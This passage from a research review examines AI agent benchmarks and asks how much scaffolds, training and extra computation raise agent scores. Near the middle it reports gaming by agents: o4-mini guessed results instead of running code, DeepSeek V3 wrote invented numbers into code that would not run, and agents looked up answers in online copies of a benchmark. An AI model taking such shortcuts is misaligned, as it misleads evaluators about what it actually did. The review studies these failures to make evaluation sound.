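### Which benchmarks hold out suitable tasks

WebArena had no held-out tasks, which was not unusual for an agent benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed 17 agent benchmarks and sorted them by how general an ability each was meant to measure. They argue that the more general the ability, the more the held-out tasks should differ from the tasks developers use to build their agents.

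| Ability | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of task in fixed conditions | More examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| One kind of task in changing conditions | Examples from different conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one field, such as web browsing | Different tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Tasks in any field | Different fields | 0 of 2 |

Only five of the 17 benchmarks in the survey had a suitable held-out set, even counting sets that designers only planned to create. Seven had no held-out set, and the other five held out tasks that were too similar to the practice tasks. ALFWorld, for example, holds out new rooms and new instances of tasks, but these belong to the same six types of household task, so a scaffold with a rule for each type could still do well. Many designers had not stated how general their benchmark was meant to be, so some of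 the survey's classifications are guesses.

Some newer benchmarks make stored answers less useful. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* bases its official leaderboard on private tasks and releases a new public set about every six months. ComtradeBench, a test of data extraction described in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, generates its data from a random seed, so evaluators can easily make new instances. But these methods are less likely to expose a rule fitted to one type of task if the new instances are also of that type.

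Private test questions also help only if evaluators use them. HAL tests agents on the public questions from GAIA and from AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, although both benchmarks keep private questions for their official leaderboards.

### Errors in published scores

Some published gains disappeared even on the original tasks. Kapoor and colleagues compared published HumanEval scores with their own results from five runs of each system.

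| System | Published, % | Reproduced mean, % (range) |
|---|---|---|
| LDB, starting from Reflexion's programs, GPT-3.5 debugs | 95.1 | 88.9 (86.6–91.5) |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 94.4 | 88.0 (82.3–91.5) |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 91.0 | 87.8 (86.0–90.9) |
| LDB, GPT-4 writes, GPT-3.5 debugs | 89.6 | 91.0 (89.0–92.1) |
| LATS with GPT-3.5 | 83.8 | 80.4 (78.7–83.5) |
| LDB with GPT-3.5 | 82.9 | 80.2 (78.7–82.9) |
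| GPT-4 alone | 75.0 | 89.6 (87.8–90.9) |

The best version of LDB beats GPT-4 alone by 20 points in the published figures but is slightly behind it in the reproduced ones. Kapoor and colleagues used a newer GPT-4 for this table, but the June 2023 version scored 86.5% alone, so the newer model probably explains only a small part of the change. The LDB paper also wrongly said that GPT-3.5, rather than GPT-4, had written the Reflexion programs that LDB started from.

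Among the other errors, the LATS evaluation checked some programs against only part of HumanEval's tests, which added about three points to its score, and it left out four problems. The Reflexion evaluation left out three problems without reporting it. The STeP evaluation left out eight WebArena tasks and counted some failures as successes. In one run, STeP tried to post a question in a forum about Pittsburgh, hit the site's limit on new posts, and correctly concluded that it could not continue, but the log recorded the run as a success.

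That posting limit affected 30 of the 129 Reddit tasks in STeP's evaluation, compared with 2 for WebArena's own agent. It may have prevented STeP from completing some tasks, so the errors don't all inflate its score, and its true score on WebArena is uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues put much of the blame on a lack of standards rather than on the agents' developers. HumanEval, for instance, has no example tests for three of its problems, because its designers built it for models that answer once. Teams whose agents needed example tests had to drop those problems or write the tests themselves.

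### Leaks and shortcuts

The HAL team discarded a scaffold from the official code for tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, because its file of worked airline examples contained real test tasks. Kapoor and colleagues had spent about $1,000 on runs with the scaffold before an automated search of the logs revealed the leak. The leaked tasks were in the prompt, so they could have raised the score even of a model that had never seen tau-bench in training.

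HAL's logs also contain shortcuts that the models took by themselves. In eight cases on AssistantBench, an agent found the answer to its task in an online copy of the benchmark or in a research paper, though in some of these cases it did not use the answer. On CORE-Bench Hard, o4-mini sometimes guessed the results instead of running the paper's code, and DeepSeek V3 wrote invented numbers into a program that would not run. The HAL team doesn't estimate how many points these shortcuts added. But a scaffold with better web search could score higher by finding published answers, and that gain would not carry over to unpublished tasks.

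Shortcuts become easier to find as agents improve. For *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) searched the CORE-Bench Hard logs again after agents had nearly reached the maximum score. They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks and possible shortcuts in 20. In some of these tasks, an agent could read the answer from an existing results file without running anything. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to reveal such problems.

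### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Many published comparisons of coding scaffolds use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for no longer reporting scores on it.

One reason is that the tests often reject correct solutions. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems (16% of the whole benchmark). In one, the tests import a function called get_annotation, but that name isn't in the task description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

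OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the solutions. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce specific details of the original fixes for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled a parameter that the tests required but the description did not, along with the software version that introduced it.

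Overfitting by the model, such as remembering a benchmark's fixes, should raise scores in every scaffold, so much of the effect cancels out when two scaffolds run the same model. But it can also hide real differences between scaffolds, because a model that remembers a fix needs little help from its scaffold. Flawed tests can hide differences too, since a better scaffold rarely helps with a test that rejects correct work. The nearly equal scores that Liu and Han found on SWE-bench Verified may therefore understate how much scaffolds differ on unfamiliar code.

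OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro instead, while acknowledging that it is imperfect. The same probes showed less contamination in that benchmark, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

### Tests on new tasks

While building CORE-Bench, its designers set aside a private group of papers to use once agents scored above 80%. They announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that they would now open it. Nadgir and colleagues have since published results on CORE-Bench OOD ("out of distribution"). Its 19 tasks may be drawn from that private set, since most come from a pool written at the same time as the original benchmark. Fifteen of them are in engineering or physics, while the original tasks cover computer science, medicine and social science.

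Nadgir and colleagues ran 12 versions of OpenAI's Codex scaffold on the new tasks and on CORE-Bench v1.1, a corrected, 39-task version of the original benchmark. The versions differed in model, amount of reasoning and number of subagents. Their average score was 94% on v1.1 and 91% on the new tasks. The gap is smaller than what a single new task adds to the score, so the high scores carried over to new fields.

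The selection of tasks may have inflated the agents' scores. After these 12 runs, the researchers examined the tasks that agents had failed and removed five they judged faulty. If those five had stayed in and every agent had failed them all, the average would have been 72%. The true figure is probably much closer to 91%, but checking only failed tasks for faults tends to raise scores.

Codex is also a general coding product that OpenAI did not build for CORE-Bench. The experiment therefore shows that a strong model in a general scaffold can handle new fields, but it provides little evidence on whether the benefits of tuning a scaffold carry over. Testing that would require running both CORE-Agent, the scaffold written for CORE-Bench, and a general scaffold on both sets of tasks.

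The corrected benchmark, v1.1, provides a partial test. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code had led CORE-Agent by 36 points on the original version, one of the largest known gaps between scaffolds. On v1.1 the lead shrank to 8 points, with Claude Code solving 35 of the 39 tasks and CORE-Agent 32. With the newer Opus 4.6, CORE-Agent solved all 39 and Claude Code 36. The tasks and grading had changed since the original comparison, and the two scaffolds used different reasoning settings, so why the gap shrank is unclear.

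Automatically written scaffolds have had mixed results on held-out tasks. Those that Gideoni and colleagues tested did not beat a plain vote on new AIME questions. Hao and colleagues' scaffolds kept a lead, but their practice tasks came from the same groups as the test tasks, which makes transfer easier than it would be to a new field.

### Transfer to other models

CORE-Agent also shows that a scaffold can transfer badly to another model. On v1.1, it scored 100% with Opus 4.6 and 82% with Opus 4.5, but 51% with GPT-5.4. Model quality doesn't explain the low score, because GPT-5.4 scored 95% in Codex at the same reasoning setting.

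Nadgir and colleagues' logs suggest part of the explanation. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 read 56% of its answers from images of charts, compared with 1% in Codex, where it usually ran the code and took the numbers from the output. Reading a chart worked well after a successful run, but agents often did it after giving up on the code, and were then right only about half the time. On one task, CORE-Agent's links to the data pointed to a folder that did not exist. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. Opus 4.6 found similarly broken links, repaired them and solved the task.

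The double-confound study tested whether scaffolds rank in the same order across models. It ran three models on 15 of tau-bench's retail tasks, using each of the four scaffolds that come with the benchmark. One of these, "Act", is ReAct without the written thoughts.

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Worked examples | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
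| Act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| ReAct | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

ReAct came last with all three models, so a scaffold's weakness may carry over from one model to another. The ranking of the models was less stable, since GPT-4o tied with Sonnet under Act but came last under ReAct.

These differences are too small to rely on. Sonnet's scores ranged from 0.533 to 0.733, a difference of three tasks, and a repeat of its run with tool calling scored 0.867, two tasks higher than the first run. The leak is also a reason for some caution about the scores with worked examples, although the HAL team found it in the airline examples and these were retail tasks.

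By contrast, the scaffold in ComtradeBench works with almost any model. Agents have to download trade records from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the cleaned set. In the original scaffold, ordinary code did nearly all of this, including retrying failed requests. Two leading models scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The grader also checked the form of a submission instead of its content, so invented records got the same score as correct ones.

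The researchers then made the models carry out the steps themselves and compared their submissions with the true records. On a task with duplicates, all seven models had submitted perfect records in the original scaffold. Without it, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5 and two smaller Claude models were still perfect, GPT-4o averaged 0.4, and Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o mini scored zero. The scaffold could make up the difference because its code contained the solution, so it would probably be of little use on a different kind of task.

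### Transfer to real work

A benchmark usually counts all failures equally, but in real work some do far more harm than others. In one of HAL's airline runs, a customer gave Claude Opus 4.1 a budget of $1,000, and it charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method. Such a task scores zero, as it would if the agent had stopped and asked for help. These runs used the scaffold with the leaked examples, so the agent made serious errors even with an unfair advantage. An agent can also get credit for doing nothing. According to the double-confound study, an agent that takes no action passes 5 of tau-bench's 115 retail tasks.

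Scores can also understate how useful an agent is, because most benchmarks leave out the people who would work with it. Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple human feedback raised GPT-4's success rate on a set of difficult programming problems from 0% to over 86%. A scaffold that makes it easy for a person to step in could be more useful than one that scores higher without human help.

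Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomised experiment on real work. Five people tried to reproduce results from 20 machine-learning and social-science papers, in 25 sessions with Codex running GPT-5.4 and 25 without AI. The researchers did not limit the selection to papers whose code was known to work, whereas CORE-Bench uses only results that its designers had reproduced and excludes code that takes more than 45 minutes to run.

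The sessions without AI took 2.11 times as long as those with Codex, and five of them hit the three-hour limit, while no Codex session did. Codex finished 19 of its 25 sessions without human help apart from the initial set-up. The participants co-wrote the paper, and there were no independently verified answers, so the experiment measured speed better than correctness. The experiment is reasonable evidence that an agent with a very high benchmark score was useful on similar real tasks. It tested only one scaffold, so it can't show whether a scaffold that scores higher on a benchmark is also more useful in practice.

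## Whether better models make scaffolds unnecessary

Many agent builders think each generation of models can do unaided what the previous one needed scaffolds to do. The evidence fits this claim reasonably well for fixing ordinary software issues. But on larger and newer tasks, richer scaffolds still add several points to scores, and some help only the stronger models.

The claim is that better models would make elaborate scaffolding such as planning prompts, forced self-review and special tools redundant, but every agent would still need a simple loop.

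### How training replaces scaffolding

When a model is trained by reinforcement learning on tasks in a code repository, browser or desktop, it succeeds more often in runs where it makes a plan, reads the test output or backs out of a dead end. Training therefore makes these habits more common, which Guo and colleagues call internalisation, and a scaffold that prompts for them then adds little.

Anthropic's engineers describe a scaffold that a newer model made unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared the limit of its context window. Summarising the history did not fix this, so the engineers built a scaffold that reset the context by starting a fresh agent with handover notes. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Claude Opus 4.5 did not have this problem, and the resets had become "dead weight".

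The SWE-agent team reached a similar conclusion about its early coding scaffold. In 2024 it put much of its effort into special tools and interfaces. A year later, it wrote that better models no longer needed most of this, and released mini-SWE-agent, whose basic loop is roughly 100 lines of Python. SWE-bench uses mini-SWE-agent for a separate leaderboard that compares models in the same minimal scaffold. With it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% on SWE-bench Verified and Claude Opus 4.7 later scored 82.0%, so models have improved substantially without an elaborate scaffold.

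### The narrowing spread on SWE-bench Verified

If newer models can do what scaffolds used to do for them, the choice of scaffold should matter less with each generation. The results that Guo and colleagues collected in June 2026 seem to show this. Six scaffolds running Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6%. Three running Claude Opus 4 or 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%, with mini-SWE-agent at 76.8%. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds therefore fell from 20 points to about 4.

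Most of that fall depends on one entry, the 33.6% from a SWE-agent run labelled 20 June 2024. Anthropic released the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that day, and the other runs that specify a version used the improved one from October. The other five scaffolds range from 49.0% to 53.6%, a spread of 4.6 points.

The Opus figures also come from two different models. The 73.2% is from Opus 4, in a scaffold with a shell and editing tools, and the two higher scores are from Opus 4.5. With Opus 4, mini-SWE-agent scored 67.6%, 5.6 points below that scaffold. Reasoning settings further complicate the comparison, since mini-SWE-agent with Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% using extended thinking and 74.4% at medium effort.

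Teams also choose what to submit, and a team whose scaffold does badly with a new model has little reason to publish the result. This would narrow the spread in scores even if new models were as sensitive to scaffolds as older ones. Scores from three scaffolds will also usually span a smaller range than scores from six.

Scaffolds also have less room to differ when scores are near the top of a benchmark. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used results from the same leaderboard but compared scaffolds on one model at a time. The table shows each scaffold's gain over mini-SWE-agent in points. To adjust for the reduced room, the figure in brackets gives the gain as a share of the tasks that mini-SWE-agent failed.

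| Scaffold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent's own score, % | 52.8 | 64.9 | 67.6 |
| OpenHands | +13.6 (29%) | +5.5 (16%) | – |
| SWE-agent | +9.6 (20%) | +4.1 (12%) | – |
| Shell and editing tools | +10.4 (22%) | +7.5 (21%) | +5.6 (17%) |

All the gains shrink in percentage points. As shares of the remaining failures, the gains from OpenHands and SWE-agent still fall by almost half, but the gain from the shell and editing tools barely changes between the two Sonnet models. The narrowing is therefore probably partly real and partly a result of higher benchmark scores leaving less room for improvement.

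Liu and Han provide better evidence because they ran the scaffolds themselves. Their three scaffolds scored nearly the same when running Claude Opus 5.5. They also tested Claude Opus 5 in modified versions of Claude Code on their 45 hard issues. Removing the file-editing tools, removing the shell, or going back to a release from a year earlier each left the score within one task of its usual level.

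They also tested a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with its written reasoning turned off. Its score fell 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose slightly in Claude Code and OpenCode. Reasoning may therefore do some of what a richer scaffold otherwise would, though the 11-point drop represents only five tasks.

Small models can depend on their scaffold far more than larger models do. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a comparison of six open-source scaffolds on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, in which one lightweight model's score varied by up to 44 points.

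### Harder benchmarks

Hu and colleagues tested the claim on tasks with more room for improvement. They ran five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and in the more elaborate OpenCode. On 300 issues from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead shrank from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. That is a change of ten tasks, which could be chance. With DeepSeek, OpenCode's lead was small for the weakest model, larger for the middle ones, and almost zero for the strongest (34.3% against mini-SWE-agent's 33.7%).

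The pattern was different on ProgramBench, in which an agent has to rebuild an existing program from scratch and can run the original to see how it behaves. OpenCode did not help weaker models more than stronger ones, and only the latest models gained consistently. On the full set of 200 tasks, Claude Code raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 52.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1 to 52.8, and OpenCode did almost as well.

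To find out why, Hu and colleagues added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. Subagents written for this kind of task, which studied the original program and compared outputs, added 5.9 points for Qwen and 4.5 for DeepSeek, and file tools added 4.6 and 3.5. Planning lists helped slightly, while general-purpose subagents and compressing the history lowered scores. In one task, the agent in mini-SWE-agent ran the original program 133 times, and its version passed 25% of the tests. With all the parts added, it ran the original 43 times, and its version passed 68%.

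The combined scaffold raised Qwen's score by 7.4 points and DeepSeek's by 6.2, using 16% and 7% more prompt tokens and somewhat more output tokens. This is one of the better results for an elaborate scaffold at similar token use. But Hu and colleagues ran every model with reasoning turned off, so the scaffold may have supplied checking that the models would do themselves with reasoning on. They also cut the step limit from 1,000 to 300, which favours a scaffold that wastes fewer steps.

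On leaderboards for other kinds of work, the gap between scaffolds has narrowed little as models have improved. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored between 33.9% and 49.6% depending on the scaffold, and the later GPT-5.3-Codex between 64.7% and 78.4%. The best scaffold failed 24% less often than the worst with GPT-5, and 39% less often with GPT-5.3-Codex. On WebArena, GPT-4o scored 31.4% in a standard browsing scaffold and 54.6% in the best specialised one. The much newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 51.2% and 71.6%, so the gap shrank from 23 points to 20.

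These entries are self-selected too, and some of the scaffolds were probably fitted to the benchmark, as STeP was. Token use also differs. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.4% on Terminal-Bench in an automatically optimised scaffold and 62.9% in a plainer one, but the optimised scaffold used a median of 755,000 input tokens per attempt, compared with 79,000 for the plainer one. The leaderboards are reasonable evidence that scaffolds still matter for recent models, but much weaker evidence that elaborate scaffolds outperform simple ones when both use the same number of tokens.

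### Training a model to do without its scaffold

Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, directly tested whether a model can absorb a scaffold. They ran a model in a scaffold, wrote out each run as one long text, and trained a second model, the "student", to produce such texts without the scaffold. The student has absorbed the scaffold if it does as well alone as the original model does in the scaffold.

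The first experiments used tiny models and two puzzles: writing strings of correctly nested brackets, and Sokoban, in which a player pushes a box to a target. One scaffold backed up whenever a checker rated the current position as unpromising. The other ran a standard search algorithm and used the model only to choose the two most likely moves from each position. Students the same size as the original model did about as well as the original without a scaffold, but much worse than the original with a scaffold. Training them on twenty times as many runs barely helped.

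Larger student models did better. On Sokoban, the largest ones overtook the backtracking scaffold. The gap between the students and the search algorithm fell from 65 points to 13 as the students grew, but none closed it. Writing out more reasoning also helped. On arithmetic problems that take 20 steps, a model matched its scaffold once its training covered at least 19 of the steps.

Gai and colleagues then used competition maths and Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. The scaffold samples several solutions, has the model combine them into new ones, and repeats this until one is left. It scored 43.6% with 85 calls per problem, compared with about 31% for a single call. The same-size student levelled off near 36%, closing less than half of that gap. A student with 4 billion parameters scored higher than its teacher, but a model of that size is already better at maths, so it may not have learned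 the scaffold's procedure. The study also compares one call with as many as 85, without a vote over the same number of answers, so it does not show that this scaffold beats retries.

The paper's theorem explains why a student model of the same size might fail however long it trains. An example is deciding whether any route leads from one place to another on a map of one-way streets. Checking whether a single street exists is trivial, so a scaffold can solve the whole problem by keeping a list of the places reached so far and querying the model about one street at a time, which takes at most N² queries for N places. Without the scaffold, the model has to combine all the facts about the streets in a fixed number of layers.

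Under standard assumptions, the problems such a network can solve in one pass all belong to a class called TC⁰. The route problem is among the hardest in another class, NL. Most computer scientists believe that TC⁰ does not contain all of NL, though this is unproven. If they are right, no model of fixed depth can answer the route question in one pass for every map.

A short chain of reasoning adds no power. If the map takes n symbols to describe and the model writes log₂ n yes-or-no steps, there are only n possible chains, and a circuit in TC⁰ could check them all in parallel.

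The theorem does not cover long chains of reasoning, and today's models can write many thousands of tokens before they answer. Its scaffold is also only a loop with a list, so the theorem gives a reason to expect that a loop and a memory help, but no reason to expect further gains from planners or reviewers. Together, the theorem and the experiments suggest that a larger model that reasons for longer can do a scaffold's work itself, while the older model may still need the scaffold.

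### When stronger models gain more

A scaffold can also require skills that weak models lack. In *Harness-Zero* (2026), a second copy of the model reviews each proposed step before the agent carries it out. Compared with an automatically optimised scaffold, this scored 1 point higher with GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 points higher with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but 1 point lower with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 12 points lower with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The Qwen reviewer replaced 66% of the steps it saw and did more harm than good. Because the gains are small, these results are better evidence that weak models review badly than that strong models benefit much from review.

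*HarnessX* (2026) reports the opposite overall trend, with the largest gains for weaker models, but it also describes a "scaffolding ceiling" beyond which a small model cannot use what the scaffold offers. These findings are compatible if a scaffold helps most on tasks at the edge of a model's ability, because the model can't use the scaffold on much harder tasks and doesn't need it on much easier ones. DeepSeek's results on SWE-bench Pro fit this pattern, which might also explain why Starace's prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive to scaffolds failed on the harder GAIA questions.

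An engineer at Anthropic reached a similar view in March 2026 after building applications with three agents, a planner, a builder and an evaluator that clicked through the result. With Opus 4.5, the three agents made a tool for creating video games in which the game could be played, while the game in a single agent's version did not respond to the controls. The three agents cost over 20 times as much as the single agent, enough to pay for about twenty single-agent attempts.

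With Opus 4.6, the engineer dropped the rule that the builder work on one feature at a time, and the builder still worked coherently for more than two hours. The evaluator had become unnecessary for tasks that the builder handled reliably alone, but it still found important gaps in a music program, including a record button that did not record. The engineer concluded that the range of useful scaffolds moves as models improve, but does not shrink.

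Old scaffold parts can do harm as well as waste money. CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, for example, may have held Opus 4.5 back. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* advises builders to ask what a scaffold can stop doing as models improve, but that can be hard to judge. When the engineer first tried a drastically simpler version, it performed worse and the engineer couldn't tell which parts mattered, so the engineer went back to removing them one at a time.

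### What each view predicts

If newer models learn to do what scaffolds now do for them, Claude Code and OpenCode should add less to the next Qwen and DeepSeek models' ProgramBench scores than the 7 to 9 points they add now, and the gain should also be smaller as a share of the remaining failures. If stronger models make better use of scaffolds, the gains should hold steady or grow. If scaffolds help mainly on tasks near the limit of a model's ability, the gains should shrink on ProgramBench as scores rise and reappear on harder tasks.

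A fair test would run both generations of models on the same tasks with reasoning turned on, repeat every run, and give mini-SWE-agent enough retries to match the richer scaffold's cost. It would also revise the scaffolds for each model, because an outdated scaffold could make scaffolding in general look useless.

Models and scaffolds may become harder to tell apart. Zhang argues in *Language Models will be Scaffolds* that a program in which a neural network calls itself is also a language model, because it too turns text into text. If developers put such programs behind their models' interfaces, scaffolds could appear to outsiders to have disappeared while the developers still depend on them.

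The third prediction is the most awkward for safety testing. If it holds, a simple loop would measure a new model well on tasks it can already do reliably, but would understate its ability most on tasks just beyond its reach, the tasks evaluators most need to know about.

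## How much a fixed model has gained after release

AI products usually improve over a year, but this doesn't show that any one model has gained anything, because the model behind a product can change. Claude Code, for example, did much better on CORE-Bench when Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Opus 4.1. The worried position concerns gains in what an already tested model can do. Such gains have happened, and the large ones came mostly from further training and from spending more on each task, and much less from cleverer scaffolds.

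### Four routes to a better agent

A deployed agent can improve in four ways:

- **A new scaffold.** The weights stay the same. Anyone with access to the model can do this.
- **More computation per task.** The agent runs for longer or makes more attempts. Anyone willing to pay can do this too.
- **Further fine-tuning.** Extra training changes the weights. The developer can always do this, while outsiders need the weights or a paid fine-tuning service, which gives them less control.
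- **A new model.** The developer swaps in a different model, so the old one has gained nothing, although users may not notice the change.

Most experiments on scaffolds test only the effect of a new scaffold, though comparisons with retry baselines also provide some evidence about the effect of computation per task. These experiments provide almost no evidence about fine-tuning, because nearly all of them deliberately hold the weights fixed. A finding that elaborate scaffolds add little therefore can't rule out further improvement in a released model.

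How much a fixed model has gained also depends on what "fixed" means. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and an updated version in June. These are two models if "fixed" refers to the weights, but if it refers only to the pre-trained base, the June update counts as a gain after release. Fixed weights is the more suitable definition for a model behind a paid interface, since outsiders can't retrain it freely, while a fixed base is more suitable for a model with public weights.

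### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024, METR published the measurement that started this debate. It wanted a rough idea of how large a safety margin evaluators should add for later improvements, so it compared how much OpenAI's training had improved GPT-4 with how much METR's staff could improve it afterwards.

The test had 195 tasks in 12 families. Agents repaired faulty servers, solved programming puzzles, built small web services, and tried to keep a program running while another program tried to shut it down. Question answering and reasoning made up 61% of the weight, which METR thought was too much. METR had not used any of the tasks while building its agents, so the results don't have the overfitting that affects many leaderboards.

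METR tested four scaffolds of increasing complexity:

- The basic scaffold had a short prompt and could run Bash and Python commands.
- The chat scaffold used OpenAI's chat format and its built-in way of calling tools.
- The third scaffold added tools for editing files, browsing, viewing images and structured reasoning.
- The last one also had the model propose eight actions at every step. A reward model, which was a copy of the same model fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them.

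Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task. METR meant this limit to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needed, and success rates had levelled off by the time agents reached it.

In the basic scaffold, the raw pre-trained GPT-4 completed 5% (±2 points) of the tasks. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, completed 30% (±6 points) in the same scaffold. METR's most elaborate scaffold raised that to 38% (±6 points). OpenAI's further training helped about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did in METR's best scaffold.

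The 8-point gain from METR's own work was not statistically significant. If the two margins of error are treated as independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points. Even the top of that range is well below the 25 points from OpenAI's training. METR's gain also came from more than scaffolding, since the eight proposals at each step took extra computation and the reward model required fine-tuning.

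METR also tested an August 2023 release of AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with LangChain, a popular toolkit for agents. Both did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold on the same model, even though METR had improved how the LangChain agent handled long outputs and commands that ran for too long. METR concluded that small differences in prompts or scaffolding can easily make an agent worse by accident. It could not test Reflexion or LATS because they need feedback on several submissions, and these tasks allowed only one.

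Some of the limitations make the estimated gains too high. METR chose tasks it expected to be suitably difficult for its agents. It included some task families only after an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one task in them, which probably exaggerates differences between agents of about that ability. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw GPT-4. A better prompt might have raised its score above 5%, which would shrink the gain credited to OpenAI.

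Other limitations make the estimates too low. The tasks were not especially dangerous, and there may be more room for improvement on tasks OpenAI had trained the model for less. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's service, which allowed training on examples but not reinforcement learning. METR also left out obvious techniques, such as training the model on human demonstrations of the tasks, and expected substantial room for improvement to remain.

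The experiment is good evidence that a skilled team working for about a year could not get dramatically more out of GPT-4 with better tools and a way to choose between actions. It is much weaker evidence about what someone with full access to the weights could have done.

### From 33% to 62% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The best-known figures on the other side come from *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), which gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified as 33% with little elicitation and 62.2% with the best public scaffold. The history of the two figures shows that the model's score rose less after release than this near-doubling suggests.

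| Set-up for Claude 3.5 Sonnet | When | Score, % |
|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues' simple loop, at most 50 messages | published February 2025 | 33.1 |
| Anthropic's simple loop, no fixed number of steps | October 2024 | 49 |
| CodeMonkeys, many candidate fixes per issue | January 2025 | 57.4 |
| CodeStory's system, scaled-up computation | December 2024 | 62.2 |

The 33% comes from a deliberately simple loop with a Bash shell, a Python shell and a file editor. Pimpale and colleagues capped each run at 50 messages and 2 million tokens, and used the October 2024 version of the model. The original June version scored 26.9% in the same loop, so another company besides OpenAI has released an improved model under an old name.

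Anthropic reported 49% for the October version around its release. Its scaffold was just as simple, with a prompt, a Bash tool and an editing tool, but a run continued until the model ended it or filled its 200,000-token context window. Anthropic's engineers had also put a lot of work into the tools, for example making the editor require absolute file paths after they saw the model mishandle relative ones. They reported that many successful runs took hundreds of turns, so the 50-message cap probably explains a good part of the 16-point gap between the two loops.

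Those 16 points, more than half of the gap, reflect a difference in how well two simple loops elicited the model's abilities. Anthropic had already achieved them in October, so they are not a gain after release. The difference is still a serious problem for safety testing, because an evaluator who used the weaker loop would have missed about a third of what the model could already do.

The remaining 13 points came later. CodeStory, a London start-up that had raised only $500,000, announced its 62.2% on 13 December 2024, about seven weeks after the new version's release, according to Dead Startups' *CodeStory*. A talk listing in AI Tinkerers' *Bitter Lesson Projects*, which gives the score as 62.4%, reports that the founders had expected clever algorithms to work best for much of that year. They then passed over "smart" methods such as tree search, the idea behind LATS, and found that "doing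 the dumb thing and scaling it works the best."

CodeStory does not seem to have published what the record cost. The closest documented case is *CodeMonkeys* (2025), which reached 57.4% with the same model for about $2,300, or $4.60 per issue. It had the model write a fix and a test script, run them, and revise both. It repeated this process many times per issue before choosing one fix. At least one candidate fix was correct for 69.8% of the issues, so the system lost about 12 points by choosing the wrong one. Shifting the budget between longer revision and more candidates often made little difference to how many issues had a correct candidate.

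Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore gained substantially after release, and a small company was able to produce the gain. But the gain came mainly from using more computation, and Anthropic could have measured much of it in October by running many attempts per issue and using a method to choose between them.

Newer models may gain more from using more tokens, at least on some tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured how much a model's success rate rises with each tenfold increase in tokens, once it has begun to solve a benchmark's tasks. On hacking challenges, newer models almost always gained more, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between release date and gain (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). The correlation was 0.60 on Terminal-Bench and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. It was 0.20 on SWE-bench Pro and close to zero on two benchmarks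 of expert and medical questions.

When evaluators test a newer model's hacking ability on a small budget, the score may be a worse guide to what a well-funded attacker could do with the model than the same test was for older models. Evaluators can measure performance at large budgets before release, but those runs are expensive.

### One model in 35 releases of a scaffold

CodeStory's system was a single attempt to set a record. Testing whether ordinary scaffold development steadily improves a fixed model's performance requires running the same weights in successive versions of a scaffold. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, which they call the first controlled study of its kind.

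One study tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code CLI, Alibaba's open-source coding scaffold, which averaged ten releases a week including previews. Every release used the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B, which the researchers ran on their own server so that nobody could update it unnoticed. Each release attempted the same 50 issues from SWE-bench Verified twice, for 3,500 runs in all.

The share of issues solved ranged from 23% to 39%, with an average of 30.5%. The rank correlation between a release's place in the sequence and its score was 0.21, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.231). One of the earliest releases had the highest score.

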